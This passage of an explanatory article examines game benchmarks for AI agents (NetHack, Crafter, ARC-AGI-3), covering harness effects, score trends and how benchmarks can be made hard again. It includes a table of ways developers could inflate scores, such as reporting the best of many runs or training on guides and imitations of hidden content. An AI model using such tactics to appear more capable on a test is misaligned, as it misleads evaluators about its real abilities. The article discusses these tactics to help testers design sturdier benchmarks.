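But a score can rise for other reasons, such as a better harness or a trick like the Earthborne Rangers card. Focused training is harder to detect, and Amber Eye shows how far it can go. Epoch AI thinks such training could plausibly improve results on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that AI companies probably haven't made it a priority. If a company did, its model's score could rise without the model getting better at other unfamiliar tasks.

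Testers can reduce this risk by using obscure games, keeping the harness fixed and checking whether a model has also improved at games it probably wasn't trained on. Focused training is a good explanation when a model improves on only one well-known game, but a general improvement is more likely when it improves on hundreds at once.

### Comparing algorithms and tracking models

Researchers use game scores both to compare learning algorithms and to track finished general-purpose models. These uses need different evidence.

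To compare two learning algorithms, researchers need several training runs of each, using agents with the same starting knowledge, observations, actions and amount of practice. Amber Eye's network is useless outside Slay the Spire, but nobody needs it elsewhere, and only the method has to carry over to other games. AlphaZero's techniques worked in chess and Go before 8e9f applied them to a card game with hidden information and chance, which is good evidence that they are general. RND, by contrast, explored most of Montezuma's Revenge but did not help NetHack agents find the Oracle. Researchers therefore have to train new agents in other games to test whether an algorithm is general.

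For a game score to track a finished model's general capability, the model's own abilities have to carry over to other tasks. To test this, testers need to use the same harness for every model, know about any training on the game, and run enough games to measure a win rate. They also need results on tasks outside games, since a high score alone does not distinguish a specialist from a generalist. The NetHack win that Kenny recorded is more interesting than a specialist's win because the model that played can also write software and solve mathematical problems.

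Mixing the two uses can produce misleading rankings. In Craftax, Cornelisse's agent scored 162 points after 20 billion steps of practice, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 116 in its single game. Ranking them by score would put a network that can only play Craftax above a general-purpose model.

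## Whether a benchmark can be built to stay hard

Game scores are useful for comparing agents only while the scores differ, which they don't if every agent fails or every agent passes. Crafter and NLE address this problem in opposite ways.

### Two ways to set the difficulty

Hafner made Crafter "challenging yet not hopeless" for the methods of 2021. The agents in the first trials got different scores, so researchers could rank methods from the start. Hafner expected agents to catch up eventually, and suggested adding new enemies, resources, items and achievements when they did. Another team later did this with Craftax.

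The final goal Küttler and colleagues chose for the NetHack Learning Environment is to win ten games in a row, which they thought no learning agent would do in the foreseeable future. They also offered the game's score and six other tasks to measure progress until agents start winning. Crafter, by contrast, uses its score as both the goal and the measure of progress.

A short test separates agents well only when at least one of them sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Suppose one agent wins 1% of its games and another wins 0.1%. The first wins ten times as often, but if each plays ten games, there is about a 90% chance that both lose all of them. Likewise, agents that win 99% and 99.9% of their games have about a 90% chance of both winning all ten.

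### For and against a distant goal

The main advantage of a very hard goal is that it leaves agents room to improve. The agents of 2020, the hand-written bot AutoAscend and GPT-6 Astra all played towards the same ending, so researchers can compare how far each got. When an easier benchmark is replaced, researchers can't directly compare old and new results, such as percentages from Crafter and Craftax.

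A distant goal such as winning NetHack is also harder to reach by tuning an agent for the test, because a win requires so many different things. Tuning can still raise substitute measures, such as the game's score, without bringing the agent closer to winning.

A very hard benchmark can also be noisy and expensive to use. When nearly every result is zero, one lucky game can decide a model's ranking, as it did for several models in BALROG's NetHack tests. Training runs on NetHack can take weeks, compared with less than a day for Hafner's Crafter runs, and fewer laboratories can afford them.

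The most serious drawback is that when every agent fails, it is hard to tell why. An agent that lacks an ability and an agent that can't see an open menu both score close to zero. Matthews and colleagues published their list of NLE's interface problems in 2026, six years after the benchmark's release. A similar problem in a newer benchmark was found within months.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small games. In each, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. The agent receives no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal.

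The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), explains how the designers tried to make existing knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if each needed a 100-line program to solve it but a single 100-line program could solve both. They published 25 games and kept the other 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

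If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a* actions, the agent earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and the software stops an agent at five times the human number. An earlier preview was much more lenient. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), it allowed up to 96,000 steps per game and used the number of actions only to break ties.

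When ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, it means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. People completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, according to data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

The best model scored 0.5% at release. In April, ARC Prize made two changes to the scoring, which it said raised scores by about half a percentage point. That increase is about as large as the best model's original score, so small differences between scores near zero mean little.

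The table shows how quickly scores then rose on the hidden games. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (both 2026). The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | not given |
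| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | not given |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | not given |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same hidden games, but the two harnesses keep different information between moves. The model reasons in private before each action. The standard harness discards this reasoning after every move, so the model has to rely on any notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and replaces the older parts with a summary when the record gets too long.

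ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, so memory mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but only 17.5% with it set to "low", an odd result that fits this explanation. A model with no private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

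OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and summarised older material. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found an even larger effect. The harness was therefore at least partly responsible for Sol's low score of 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had treated, weeks before OpenAI's post, as evidence that AI struggles with a type of intelligence that people have.

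ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to succeed under these conditions. However, the people in its human tests did not lose their thoughts after each move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they had. Most of the 37-point gap probably reflects how well Astra writes notes for itself. This skill is useful, but the designers set out to measure four others: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

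The result would be much less convincing if it had come from a harness built for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to all users but rejects software made for the benchmark. One specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported about 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program. They built it for ARC-AGI-3 and tested it on the public games, whereas Astra's 99.9% came from general settings and hidden games.

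With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could finish. A little over five months after the release, Astra had essentially beaten the 55 hidden games in that test by the designers' standard of human efficiency.

### How long benchmarks last

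The lifetimes below end at different milestones, some much stricter than others. The two older ARC benchmarks are sets of static puzzles, not games.

| Benchmark | Release | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 53.5% in a competition, 2024 | About five years |
| NLE | 2020 | First win by a language-model agent, September 2026 | Six years |
| Crafter | 2021 | Human return within 1 million steps, 2025, on Craftax-Classic | About four years |
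| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 90.4% by Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9% by GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Five months |

Release dates, rather than the durability of the designs, explain much of why NLE stayed hard longer than ARC-AGI-3. For most of NLE's six years, sufficiently capable models did not exist, while ARC-AGI-3 came out only months before they did. The same model reached both milestones in the same month, although the benchmarks were released nearly six years apart. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed below 20% until 2024, so even a long period of slow progress does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay hard for years more.

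The milestones also differ in strictness. NLE is still unsolved by its own definition, while ARC-AGI-3 has little room left above 99.9%.

Designers have been poor at predicting how long their benchmarks will stay hard. In April 2026, derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, began testing models on a private ten-room adventure. The author expected its main puzzle, a crank that turned a room elsewhere in the dungeon, to stop models for a long time. Four months later, Opus 5 finished the whole adventure in 76 turns, compared with 48 for perfect play. The author had added a map and a list of hypotheses to the harness in the meantime, so the success was not due to the model alone.

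### Ways to make a game hard again

Testers can make a benchmark hard again by changing the game or the rules for playing it. Each change below adds something to the test, but developers can get around all of them.

| Change | Ability it adds to the test | How developers could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer win streaks | Reliability | Run many series and report the best |
| Random characters | Adapting to different strengths and weaknesses | Prepare a separate strategy for each role |
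| Voluntary restrictions | Finding a new plan without the usual tools | Train on advice for each known restriction |
| Limits on steps or cost | Efficiency | Move the work to something the limit does not count |
| Closed-book play | Using memory and discovering things during play | Train on the guides beforehand |
| Altered rules | Noticing that familiar knowledge is wrong | Train on many altered versions |
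| New content | Coping with unfamiliar situations | Train on imitations of the new content |
| Games generated without end | Learning one new game after another | Learn the patterns that the generator repeats |

To have an even chance of winning 50 games in a row instead of ten, an agent would need to win 98.6% of its games instead of 93.3%. It would have to make fewer mistakes but wouldn't need new skills. NetHack's official voluntary restrictions, called "conducts", change the problem more. For example, a hero who wears no armour has to survive in other ways. Testers could also combine restrictions and draw a combination at random before each game. Ten independent restrictions would give 1,024 combinations, too many for guides to cover individually. Testers would first have to check that a person can win under the combinations they use.

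ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not reasoning or tool use. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote programs that simulated the games, including one that predicted the movements of patrols in a maze. It could test plans in its own simulation without using actions. Crafter agents with world models get around the 1-million-step limit in much the same way.

A cost limit would count this extra work. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. But a fixed limit becomes easier to meet as prices fall. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, Migdał tested models on Baba Is You, a game in which players push words to change the rules. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved the first eight levels in every attempt for a total of $5.38, while its predecessor had cost $124.31 and failed some attempts.

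Making NetHack closed-book by taking away its wiki and source code would not remove what a model learned from them in training. Even puzzles that designers tried to protect can end up in training data. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number for green, although the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material.

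The ARC-AGI-3 competition requires closed-book play and limits computing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model, one GPU, nine hours and no internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses for each game. The competition's restrictions made the test harder than it was for Astra with the Provider Adapter, but did not keep scores low. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56% in the final results, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

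Changing a game's rules would test whether an agent can stop relying on what it has read about the game. Adding levels can extend a test without changing its rules. Five models succeeded on every attempt at Migdał's first stage, so it could no longer distinguish between them. The models solved between six and 14 of the next 15 levels, and none solved the last one. But four models tied at 14, so this stage may not stay useful for long either.

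The text adventure's creator considered enlarging the dungeon or randomising its paths, but saw little point because the models had already shown the abilities the game was meant to test. A harder version is worth building only if it tests something else, or tests the same ability much more severely.

NetHack and Crafter already generate endless worlds, but the rules stay the same. A generator that also invented new rules would make a stronger test, but developers could use it to produce endless training games too. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model create puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. Designers could use the paper's program-length test to reject games that are too similar, but they would still need people to confirm that the games are solvable.

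### The game or the conditions

Whether a benchmark stays hard depends more on the conditions of play than on the game. Crafter is still hard for agents limited to 1 million steps, but much easier for agents given 100 billion. ARC-AGI-3 became almost trivial for Astra once it could keep its reasoning. NetHack is far easier for a search that can return to earlier states than for a player with one life.

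The game still matters because it limits what testers can measure by changing the conditions. No restriction could make a corridor of ten squares test long-term planning, but NetHack has enough roles, items and dangers for testers to make it harder in many ways.

Even so, a fixed game played under fixed conditions is unlikely to stay hard while agents keep improving, especially if people can already succeed at it. An impossible game would stay unsolved, but it would be useless as a test. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts that it has to keep replacing its benchmarks. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the invention of new ideas.

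A more realistic aim is a benchmark that testers can make harder without losing the comparison with earlier agents. In NetHack, they can require a longer winning streak, forbid armour or take away the wiki without changing the game itself. They can keep the comparison by also running new agents on the old version of the test.
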